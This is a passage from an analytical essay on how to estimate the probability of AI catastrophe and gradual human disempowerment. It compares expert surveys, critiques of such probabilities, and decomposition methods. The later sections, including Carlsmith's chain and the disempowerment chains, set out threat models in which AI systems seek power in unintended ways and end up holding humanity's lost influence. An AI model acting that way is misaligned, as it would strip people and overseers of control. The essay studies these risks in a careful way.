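The effect of definitions is clearest when two surveys share a threshold. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of about 15%. In the Delphi study, which also counts a loss of $100 billion, experts gave a similar 13% to 21% to each of the five risks they rated most severe. For AI-related catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, the LEAP experts' figures for 2030 are only 0.08% and 1%.

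The match is partly a coincidence, since LEAP counts events with as few as 50 deaths and the Delphi study covers each risk separately. Still, most of the difference between the two sets of figures disappears when both count large financial losses. Someone who compared the Delphi figures only with LEAP's figures for mass death might conclude that one group was far more alarmed than the other.

**Time horizon.** LEAP's estimates for mass death rise 25-fold between 2030 and 2100 in the slow scenario and 10-fold in the rapid one. The horizon could matter even more for gradual disempowerment, because much of the harm might come decades after its causes. One Delphi expert suspected that only action in the next five years might prevent the worst loss of agency. Someone with this view could rate the harm by 2030 as low and still think it the most urgent problem on the list. Saeri and colleagues chose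 five years so that experts could draw on visible trends. This makes the answers better grounded but leaves out most of the period that *Gradual Disempowerment* is about.

**AI progress.** The LEAP figures for slow and rapid progress differ by a factor of five in both 2050 and 2100, so an overall estimate depends heavily on how likely each scenario is. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI was defined as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that this agreement is reached before 2100, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Combined with the 80% figure, this implies a chance of about 20% by 2039. The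 rapid scenario is more demanding and has an earlier deadline, so these experts should presumably give it well under 20%.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. The forecasters in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

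Different views about the speed of progress can roughly double the catastrophe estimate, even if the risk within each scenario stays the same. If only the slow and rapid scenarios were possible and rapid progress had a 10% chance, the probability of mass death by 2100 would be 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. With a 50% chance, which is in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, it would be 6%. This calculation is rough because the two groups' forecasts do not describe exactly the same systems, and real progress could fall between the scenarios.

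There are good reasons to give the rapid scenario more weight than the panel's own timelines imply. When the eighth wave began, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took human experts about 1.5 hours, according to the evaluation organisation METR. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first and eighth waves expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

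Forecasters thought faster progress would make both gradual disempowerment and mass death more likely, because society would have less time to adapt. But faster progress might also turn some slow losses of control into sudden ones, which would count as a different harm. The probability of gradual disempowerment therefore need not rise by the same factor as the probability of mass death.

The Delphi study's business-as-usual figures assume that nobody adds new measures against AI risks, but forecasters don't expect that. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The 18% for power centralization therefore rests on an assumption that may well be false. The 11% may be closer to a forecast, although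 restricting a release for safety reasons would do little to stop power from concentrating in the companies that already have AI.

People's estimates can depend on the format of the question. After a large forecasting tournament in 2022, its organisers asked some members of the public for the probability of human extinction as a percentage, and others for odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The typical answer was a few per cent in the first group and around one in tens of millions in the second, which is lower by a factor of about a million.

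The two groups probably gave such different answers because most people have no precise number in mind and choose one that seems small for the format, not because their expectations differed that much. On a percentage scale, 1% or 2% seems small, but with odds, "1 in 50" seems high and it is easy to add more zeros. This is a serious problem for any survey of the public on remote risks. It probably matters less for people who forecast often, and even less for outcomes they consider fairly likely, because 40% and "2 in 5" are both easy to understand.

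The response format can affect experts' estimates too. A Delphi expert who thought a catastrophe had a one-in-10,000 chance would have had to give it 0.01 points out of 100. One panel member noticed that many experts' estimates seemed to fall by about five points in the mitigation scenario, and wondered how much bias there was in choosing such round numbers.

Surveys also combine answers in different ways. LEAP mostly reports medians, while the Delphi study reports means. If nine experts give a risk a 1% chance and one gives it 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about what probability to give catastrophic outcomes, and such disagreement is what makes the median and mean differ.

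### Differences between the people

Some groups give higher estimates than others even when they answer the same question. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters forecast the same long-term risks, debated them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Months of debate did little to narrow these gaps.

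Selection may explain part of this. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers, so a survey of AI risk specialists will include many worried people whatever the actual risk. The Delphi study may be unusually prone to this problem because it included people who nominated themselves, and each expert rated only risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most. Saeri and colleagues also note that their experts have no record of accurate forecasts and that 79% came from Europe or North America.

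But expertise does not always lead to higher estimates. For the smaller event in LEAP's ninth wave, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, superforecasters gave a median of 70% and experts 62%. The public gave only 35%, even though they were less likely than experts to expect AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive. The superforecasters' scepticism in 2022 was about extreme outcomes, so it does not imply that they would give a low probability to a slow loss of influence, which involves no extreme event and could come about through ordinary commercial and political decisions.

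*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a 2023 project that examined whether discussion could resolve the remaining disagreement. In this adversarial collaboration, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger worked together to find out why they disagreed. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. Few participants changed their minds much. By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

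Each side had heard the other's arguments at length, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. The groups had broadly similar expectations of AI over the next few years, but different views of how the world usually works. The concerned participants thought that creating systems more capable than people was dangerous by default, so they wanted strong evidence that it would go well. The sceptics thought that predicting a catastrophe within decades was an extraordinary claim. They expected slower change, and they expected people to respond to problems along the way, as they have with earlier technologies.

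The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included severe falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was then about 30% and the concerned group's about 40%. Much of their disagreement about 2100 was therefore about how soon and how completely things would go wrong.

This result matters for gradual disempowerment, which is slow and could happen without killing anyone. A sceptic who gives extinction by 2100 a 0.12% chance might still think it quite likely that AI will take over most important decisions within a few centuries. But neither of the project's questions measured that directly. The one about 2100 covered extinction or unrecoverable collapse, and the longer-term one covered falls in population and wellbeing, so a future in which people lived well but had no influence would not count under either.

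## Can any number be justified, and in what form should it be stated?

When well-informed people still disagree after eight weeks of debate, an outsider needs some way to tell whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no such way exists for existential risk from AI, and that governments should not base policy on the published estimates. They were writing mainly about human extinction, and slow harms differ in ways that weaken only part of their argument.

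### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability needs justification. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. They argue that governments have a special duty to give reasons, because a state should not limit its citizens' freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past frequencies, a trusted model, or personal judgement backed by a track record.

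Past frequencies work well for car insurance because an insurer can count accidents among similar drivers. Using a different set of past data might shift the estimate by perhaps 20%, but it would still be accurate enough to set a premium. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

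A trusted model can give a probability even without past cases, but nobody has such a model for technological progress and politics. In one Sherlock Holmes story, a thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them, and Holmes understands the search well enough to put the chance of catching him at exactly two-thirds. Similarly, scientists extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture.

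A forecaster with neither frequencies nor a model can still point to past successes, but skill in one field may not carry over to another. Few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicted that aliens would land within a year. Long-term forecasts also take decades to check. Researchers have tried to avoid this wait with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In a test on Covid-19 policies, it worked as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the method assumes forecasters get closer to the truth when they try harder, which is doubtful when they have little evidence to study.

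### Which parts apply to slow harms

Past frequencies are more useful for estimating the probability of slow harms than of extinction, at least in the early stages of those harms. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this themselves. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list job losses, concentration of power and democratic backsliding among the systemic risks of AI, and find "plenty of precedent" for such disruption in the history of technology. They consider these risks far more important than sudden catastrophe if AI turns out to be a normal technology, but "unlikely to be existential". That is also a rough probability, and they give neither a number nor a method for it.

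History has many examples of elites excluding most people from power, but none of a society that could do without most people's work. Historical frequencies might therefore support an estimate of how often democracies become authoritarian, but not of the probability that all humans permanently lose their influence.

People who offer a probability only as their personal degree of confidence still face the problem of choosing a reference class. Before giving a one-off event a probability, they have to decide what kind of event it is, and each description suggests a different number. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against probabilities of AI doom, cites the philosopher Alan Hájek on this point.

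The objection about models applies almost unchanged to slow harms. The Cosmos Institute essay contrasts AI with Covid-19, for which researchers could build epidemiological models from hospital data and test them against actual deaths. Researchers have measured how much worse doctors become at finding tumours unaided after using AI, but nobody has a tested model for estimating the probability that a whole society will lose its influence from such measurements.

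A model can also leave out possibilities that nobody has thought of. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that any estimate of AI doom suffers from "state-space uncertainty" (doubt about whether the list of possible outcomes is complete) and "option uncertainty" (doubt about what the available choices would lead to). Both seem serious in forecasts of slow social change. Someone in 1900 predicting the effects of the car might have listed accidents and dust but missed the growth of suburbs.

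Slow harms differ most from extinction in that forecasters can build a track record on them. Nobody could score a correct forecast of extinction, but a society would pass through many stages on the way to gradual disempowerment, and forecasters can make predictions about those stages. Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, has begun to build such a record. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows experts' probabilities for political events beside versions corrected for the experts' measured pessimism, and keeps questions on display after they resolve. The correction is possible only because these experts have made enough checkable forecasts to reveal their pessimism.

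Success on short-term questions may not identify the people with the best long-term judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

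The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. This is a reason to prefer a panel's median estimate to one well-known person's, although a median cannot remove an error that most of the panel shares. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, and treats how to extend such methods to long-term questions as an open problem.

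### How many forecasts would expose an error

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can hide large errors about rare events. Their example uses two common scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and an 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, and a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score.

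In the example, the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F knows each probability and states it. Forecaster G knows them too but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% even to a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but the scores take a very long time to show it.

F and G differ on only one event in a hundred, and even then their scores differ little. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is about 0.000025 points per forecast under the logarithmic score and about 0.0000003 under the Brier score. Luck makes individual scores vary by about 0.3 points. Its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many. For F's advantage to stand out, F and G must each make on the order of 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

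These figures are so large partly because F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, luck affects both alike and mostly cancels out, so roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. About 1,000 of those would be for events with a true probability below 1%. Around five of these events would happen, compared with the ten expected from G's forecasts.

Even 100,000 forecasts would take a person 27 years at ten a day. An AI system could make them much faster, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. But no one could score the forecasts until enough suitable events had happened or failed to happen. For estimates below 1%, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100, Narayanan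 and Kapoor are right for practical purposes.

Many estimates for slow harms are much higher, and errors in that range are far easier to detect. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 13 comparable, independent events, and another gives each a 40% chance. If 10% is right, one or two of the events will typically happen. Seeing exactly one is about 32 times as probable at 10% as at 40%, and seeing exactly two is about five times as probable. An observer who started with even odds would typically end up at about 19 to 1 in favour of 10%, or about 95% sure, after all 13 events. If 40% is right, it typically takes only nine or ten events to become equally sure of that.

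The scoring rules work well enough for mid-range estimates, but there are too few comparable events to score. Countries could serve as separate cases, but those that trade with one another and use the same few AI models would tend to succeed or fail together, so 13 of them might provide little more information than two or three. Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to test. Someone who predicts which professions will lose skills after adopting AI could have a dozen results within a decade, though these professions would not be fully independent either.

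### Doubt applies to low estimates too

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a less clear one. Words also mean different things to different readers. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), the UN climate panel's guide to expressing uncertainty in its reports, mentions evidence that readers interpret words such as "unlikely" differently depending on how bad the outcome would be.

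Numbers also make changes of opinion easier to see. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus collectively put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. Their combined forecast reached 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This shows that a group can put a useful number on an event with few close precedents, but these forecasters had fresh evidence every day and an answer within three months.

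In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that policy disagreements are much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities. He compares this to economic forecasting. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, and central banks track the answers. The comparison supports asking the same people the same question repeatedly, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does. It gives less reason to trust the answers, because inflation forecasts can be checked against monthly statistics, but nobody publishes a figure for humanity's influence.

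People can also interpret the same probability differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

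Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about risk estimates creates a problem for their own position. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is low or that restrictions would raise it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that people who want to limit others' freedom bear the burden of proof, and they use high estimates to meet it. This rule is reasonable for onerous restrictions. But it only determines who must give reasons, so it does not make a low estimate more accurate, and it has little force against measures that restrict nobody.

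The philosopher Richard Chappell draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he argues that anyone unsure how best to estimate the chance of a global existential catastrophe this century should give some weight to each of several methods, some reassuring and some alarming. He arrives at roughly 0.1% to 5% for all causes together, which he admits are "basically made-up numbers". In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026), he adds that philosophers who dismiss AI risk rarely make clear whether they consider it negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't, and he finds both positions unreasonable.

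Chappell's method would also work for slow harms, though his figures concern other outcomes. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to a view on which gradual disempowerment has a 1% chance, and 10% weight to a view on which it has a 50% chance. The average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, and 5 of those 5.9 percentage points come from the alarming view. The result depends mainly on how much weight the alarming view deserves, which is what sceptics and worried people disagree about. Still, the method rules out treating the risk as zero unless one is almost certain that every alarming view is wrong.

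The dispute is narrower than the essay's title suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. They want forecasters to publish their reasoning and evidence alongside their numbers. A 20% estimate for gradual disempowerment without an explanation gives a sceptic no reason to change their mind. If the forecaster also explains how they reached it, the sceptic can at least find the step they reject.

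### A range of probabilities

A forecaster who has no reason to prefer 10% to 20% can give a range. A range of 5–30% means the forecaster thinks the evidence rules out probabilities below 5% or above 30% but does not favour any one number in between. This avoids false precision, and two people with overlapping ranges can see that they may not disagree.

Critics ask what a probability range refers to. A range for a physical quantity, such as the height of a mountain, is a claim about where the true value lies, but a one-off event has no measurable "true probability" for the range to contain. The best reply is that the range describes how far the evidence constrains a reasonable person's opinion.

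The more practical objection is that a wide range may not settle what to do. Suppose a measure is worth taking only if the probability of the harm is above 10%. Someone whose range is 1–5% should reject it, and someone whose range is 20–60% should support it, but someone whose range is 5–30% can't tell either way. Deciding by the low end would mean doing nothing until the evidence was strong, while deciding by the high end would mean taking expensive precautions against any harm that nobody could rule out. Using the midpoint brings back the single number that the range was supposed to replace.

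New evidence can widen a probability range. Suppose a forecaster's range for a harm is 5–30%, and researchers then observe something three times as probable if the harm is on its way as if it is not. This triples the odds of harm at both ends, so the range becomes about 14–56%, which is 42 points wide instead of 25. A range is most useful when the same decision is right at both ends, as with policies that help even if the risk is low.

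### Belief and Plausibility

A wide range shows that a forecaster is unsure, but it does not separate chance from missing knowledge. To distinguish them, Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests two measures from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

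Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a die. Suppose you have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If someone asked for a probability, you might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

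For AI, an expert divides a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), leaving ignorance out. Two experts can then give the same probability and mean very different things:

| Case | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
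| The half-seen die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows very little | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts could both answer "25%" in a survey for different reasons. One thinks the matter is well understood and comes down to chance, while the other has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker might respond to the first by preparing for the catastrophe and to the second by funding research.

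Lohn also shows that people with very different probabilities could agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the concerned group's probability was at one stage 25%, about 250 times the sceptics' 0.1%. If the concerned group's triplet were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], both would have the same Belief and would disagree only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe. Lohn thinks the real groups probably differed on both sides of the question, but nobody asked them in a way that would show it.

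One weakness is that the probability depends on how one treats ignorance. By leaving it out, Lohn assumes that the unknown evidence would resemble the known. If the expert who knows very little split the 0.996 assigned to ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the probability would be about 50% instead of 25%. If that expert instead found a little more evidence for catastrophe, raising C from 0.001 to 0.002 and reducing ignorance by the same amount, Lohn's formula would give 40%. A probability that changes this much with so little evidence is a poor guide to action, although the triplet at least makes the problem visible.

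The best-known problem is combining sources that conflict. Suppose two experts give a catastrophe 15% and 20%, and neither admits any ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the matching entries gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 against it. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which comes from multiplying each expert's weight for catastrophe by the other's weight against it.

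Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so both Belief and Plausibility become 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the analyst assumes instead that everything beyond the experts' 15% and 20% is ignorance, Belief rises to 32% and Plausibility to 100%, even though the experts' estimates are the same in all three cases.

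Dempster's rule can give strange results when it combines conflicting opinions, as an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh shows. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Because a tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, the rule makes it certain, although both doctors thought it very improbable.

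Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is rarely true for gradual disempowerment because most of them have read the same few papers. When experts share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which produces something close to an average. He calls the variety of rules and their odd results an important shortcoming. He does not claim that Belief and Plausibility are more accurate than probabilities.

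His simplest proposal avoids most of these difficulties. Policymakers should keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. An expert can answer in words, and nobody has to combine the answers with a formula.

### Separate scales for confidence and likelihood

The UN climate panel uses separate scales for the probability of an outcome and the quality of the evidence when it reports uncertain findings to governments. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "unlikely" 0–33% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors judge confidence by the evidence, which they rate as limited, medium or robust, and by how far experts agree.

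The distinction matters because two equal probabilities can have very different support. People can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but would change that estimate on hearing that one had lost its last ten matches. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not", which means 33–66%, to express a lack of knowledge.

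The guidance also ties the form of a statement to how much is known. If scientists understand a process poorly or cannot measure it, authors should describe the evidence and the level of agreement, explain what drives the process, and give no confidence level. If the effect could be positive or negative, they should describe the conditions for each. As knowledge improves, they can give the effect's direction, then its order of magnitude, then a range. They should state a probability for an outcome only when their confidence is high.

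Under these rules, a report on gradual disempowerment would probably say "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no number for the total effect. But it could be more definite about parts of the argument, because the guidance calls for assessing causes and effects separately. It might express medium confidence that AI will replace a large share of human work by some date, and much lower confidence that this would weaken political rights.

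Authors have found the system hard to apply. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three special reports from the climate panel, notes criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently in an earlier assessment and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. Some authors treat "very likely" and "very high confidence" as nearly the same. Others use likelihood for a study's result and confidence for their own opinion of it. Readers can also mistake "low confidence that people will lose influence" for "people will probably keep their influence", although it means only that the evidence is weak.

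A bigger drawback for slow AI harms is that the rules prevent experts from giving numbers where governments most need help. A minister who reads "limited evidence, low agreement" still has to decide whether to spend a million pounds or a billion, and will probably rely on a private guess. It seems better for people who have studied the evidence to give a rough range, if they label it as judgement.

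### A model statement

The best candidate for a defended estimate is a harm that takes years to develop but whose outcome somebody will measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about authoritarianism in large economies meets both conditions, though it covers only one possible stage of disempowerment. An estimate for a permanent loss of influence by all humans would use the same headings, but its range would depend far more on judgement.

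The median expert gave a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would turn authoritarian under rapid AI progress, and a 5% chance that at least three would. These figures are roughly what would result if each country independently had a 12% chance. The countries' chances are surely connected, since rapid AI progress would affect all eight, but the calculation shows what the panel's answer implies about a single country.

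A sceptic could argue that 12% per country is too high. None of the eight countries has been authoritarian since the Democracy Index began in 2006, and the same experts foresee little change when the question assumes nothing about AI. With 7% per country, the chance of at least two falls to about 10%. Someone more worried about surveillance and automated policing might prefer 15% per country, which gives about 34%. The limits of 7% and 15% do not come from data but from a judgement about how far a reasonable person could move from the panel's median. A reader who rejects them can substitute others and repeat the calculation.

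| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies at least two of the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada as authoritarian |
| Horizon | In the index for 2040 |
| Conditions | AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The estimate includes whatever governments and citizens do in response, and causes unrelated to AI |
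| Range | 10–35%, with 25% as the best single figure |
| Quality of evidence | Limited evidence: one expert panel, no past case among these countries, and no tested model linking AI progress to the index. The range is a judgement, and the climate panel's rules would not allow it |
| What would change it | Upwards: one of the eight becomes authoritarian by 2033, or several lose ground in the index together after rapid AI progress. Downwards: AI progress is rapid, and all eight keep their scores until 2035 |

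## How can an estimate be built up from its parts?

There are no past cases of gradual disempowerment to count, but forecasters can break the outcome into steps that would have to happen one after another. They estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, then multiply these probabilities together. This method is called decomposition. For example, if a student has a 50% chance of getting a job interview and a 40% chance of getting the job once she has an interview, her overall chance of getting the job is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%.

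For three steps A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule always holds, so mistakes come from wrong probabilities for the steps or from leaving out other ways to reach the outcome.

### Carlsmith's chain for power-seeking AI

The best-known example for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joseph Carlsmith first made public in April 2021. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. Carlsmith estimated how likely each of six steps was to happen by 2070:

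| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
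| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six steps | about 5% |

By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate had risen to over 10%. The total doubles if the probability of each of the first five steps rises by only about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%. This sensitivity makes the result unstable. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

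The chain does help people work out which probabilities new evidence should change. Someone persuaded by the forecasts of rapid AI progress described earlier might raise the probability of the first step from 65% to 95%. If nothing else changes, the overall probability rises only to about 7.5%. Anyone who thinks rapid progress makes catastrophe far more likely has to explain which other step it affects.

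### A chain for gradual disempowerment

Carlsmith's chain doesn't fit gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any AI system seeking power. The chain below follows the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and starts with AI replacing human work. The probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic, and they belong to a more optimistic forecaster than the one who imagined 1,000 futures earlier. The last step has an end date because nobody can observe that a loss is permanent.

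| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, AI does most of the work that people are now paid to do | 80% | 80% |
| Governments and large firms can manage without most people's labour, taxes and spending | 50% | 40% |
| By 2100, most people have lost most of their influence | 50% | 20% |
| AI systems, and not a small group of people, hold the influence that people have lost | 30% | 6% |
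| No humans have regained it by 2150 | 50% | 3% |

If all five steps happen, the outcome happens, but it could also happen when one of them fails. The probability of all five steps together is therefore only a lower limit on the probability of the outcome. The same is true of the premises and conclusion of any valid argument, meaning one whose premises guarantee its conclusion. If the premises have a joint probability of 3%, the conclusion could still have a probability of 60%. The limit is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it.

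Carlsmith describes his 5% as a lower limit because it leaves out scenarios in which one of his six premises is false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add only one or two percentage points for such cases, because he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if one of the premises turned out to be false.

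To turn a lower limit into an estimate, a forecaster has to look for other routes to the outcome. One way is to suppose each step in turn fails and ask how the outcome could still happen. Even if people still do most paid work in 2070, for example, ministers, judges and executives could rely on AI advice that they can't check, as the regulator did in the trading story, and there could be nobody able to overrule it.

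Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that leaders rely on such advice by 2070. If they do, there is a 25% chance that they can't govern without it by 2100. If that happens, there is a 20% chance that nobody else can either, and then a 50% chance that no humans recover the ability by 2150. The chance that all four happen is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2%.

The probability that at least one of two routes leads to the outcome is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both do. If the replacement of work (3%) and the advice route (2%) never both lead to the outcome, the total is 5%. If the advice route succeeds only in futures where the replacement of work would have been enough, the total stays at 3%. Adding the advice route can therefore raise the total to 5%, as would raising the chance that AI systems hold the lost influence from 30% to 50%.

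There may be other routes by which AI systems come to hold power. In 14% of this forecaster's futures, a small group of people holds power in 2100. The AI systems that keep the group in power could later take over from it. If they did so by 2150 in a tenth of those futures, that would add 1.4 percentage points to the probability that AI systems hold power in 2150.

### Imagining that the earlier steps have happened

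A forecaster has to judge each step by imagining a world where the earlier ones have already happened, which is hard. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that power-seeking systems would disempower nearly everyone, but this assumes they have already done over $1 trillion of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Someone picturing today's world would probably give a much lower number.

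The mistake can be large even if it affects only one step. Suppose the forecaster is judging whether most people will lose their influence, at a point in the chain where governments no longer need their citizens. If the forecaster pictures today's governments, which do need them, and therefore gives 10% instead of 50%, the total for the five-step chain falls from 3% to 0.6%.

Imagining the earlier steps properly can also lower the probability of a later one. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that power-seeking systems will not do $1 trillion of damage, partly because he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings first. Similarly, mass unemployment would be hard to miss and might make voters more determined to keep control of their government.

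### Steps that share a cause

Several steps can depend on the same unknown fact. For example, nobody knows whether political rights can last when governments no longer need their citizens. If rights can last, people will probably keep their influence, and those who lose it will have a better chance of regaining it.

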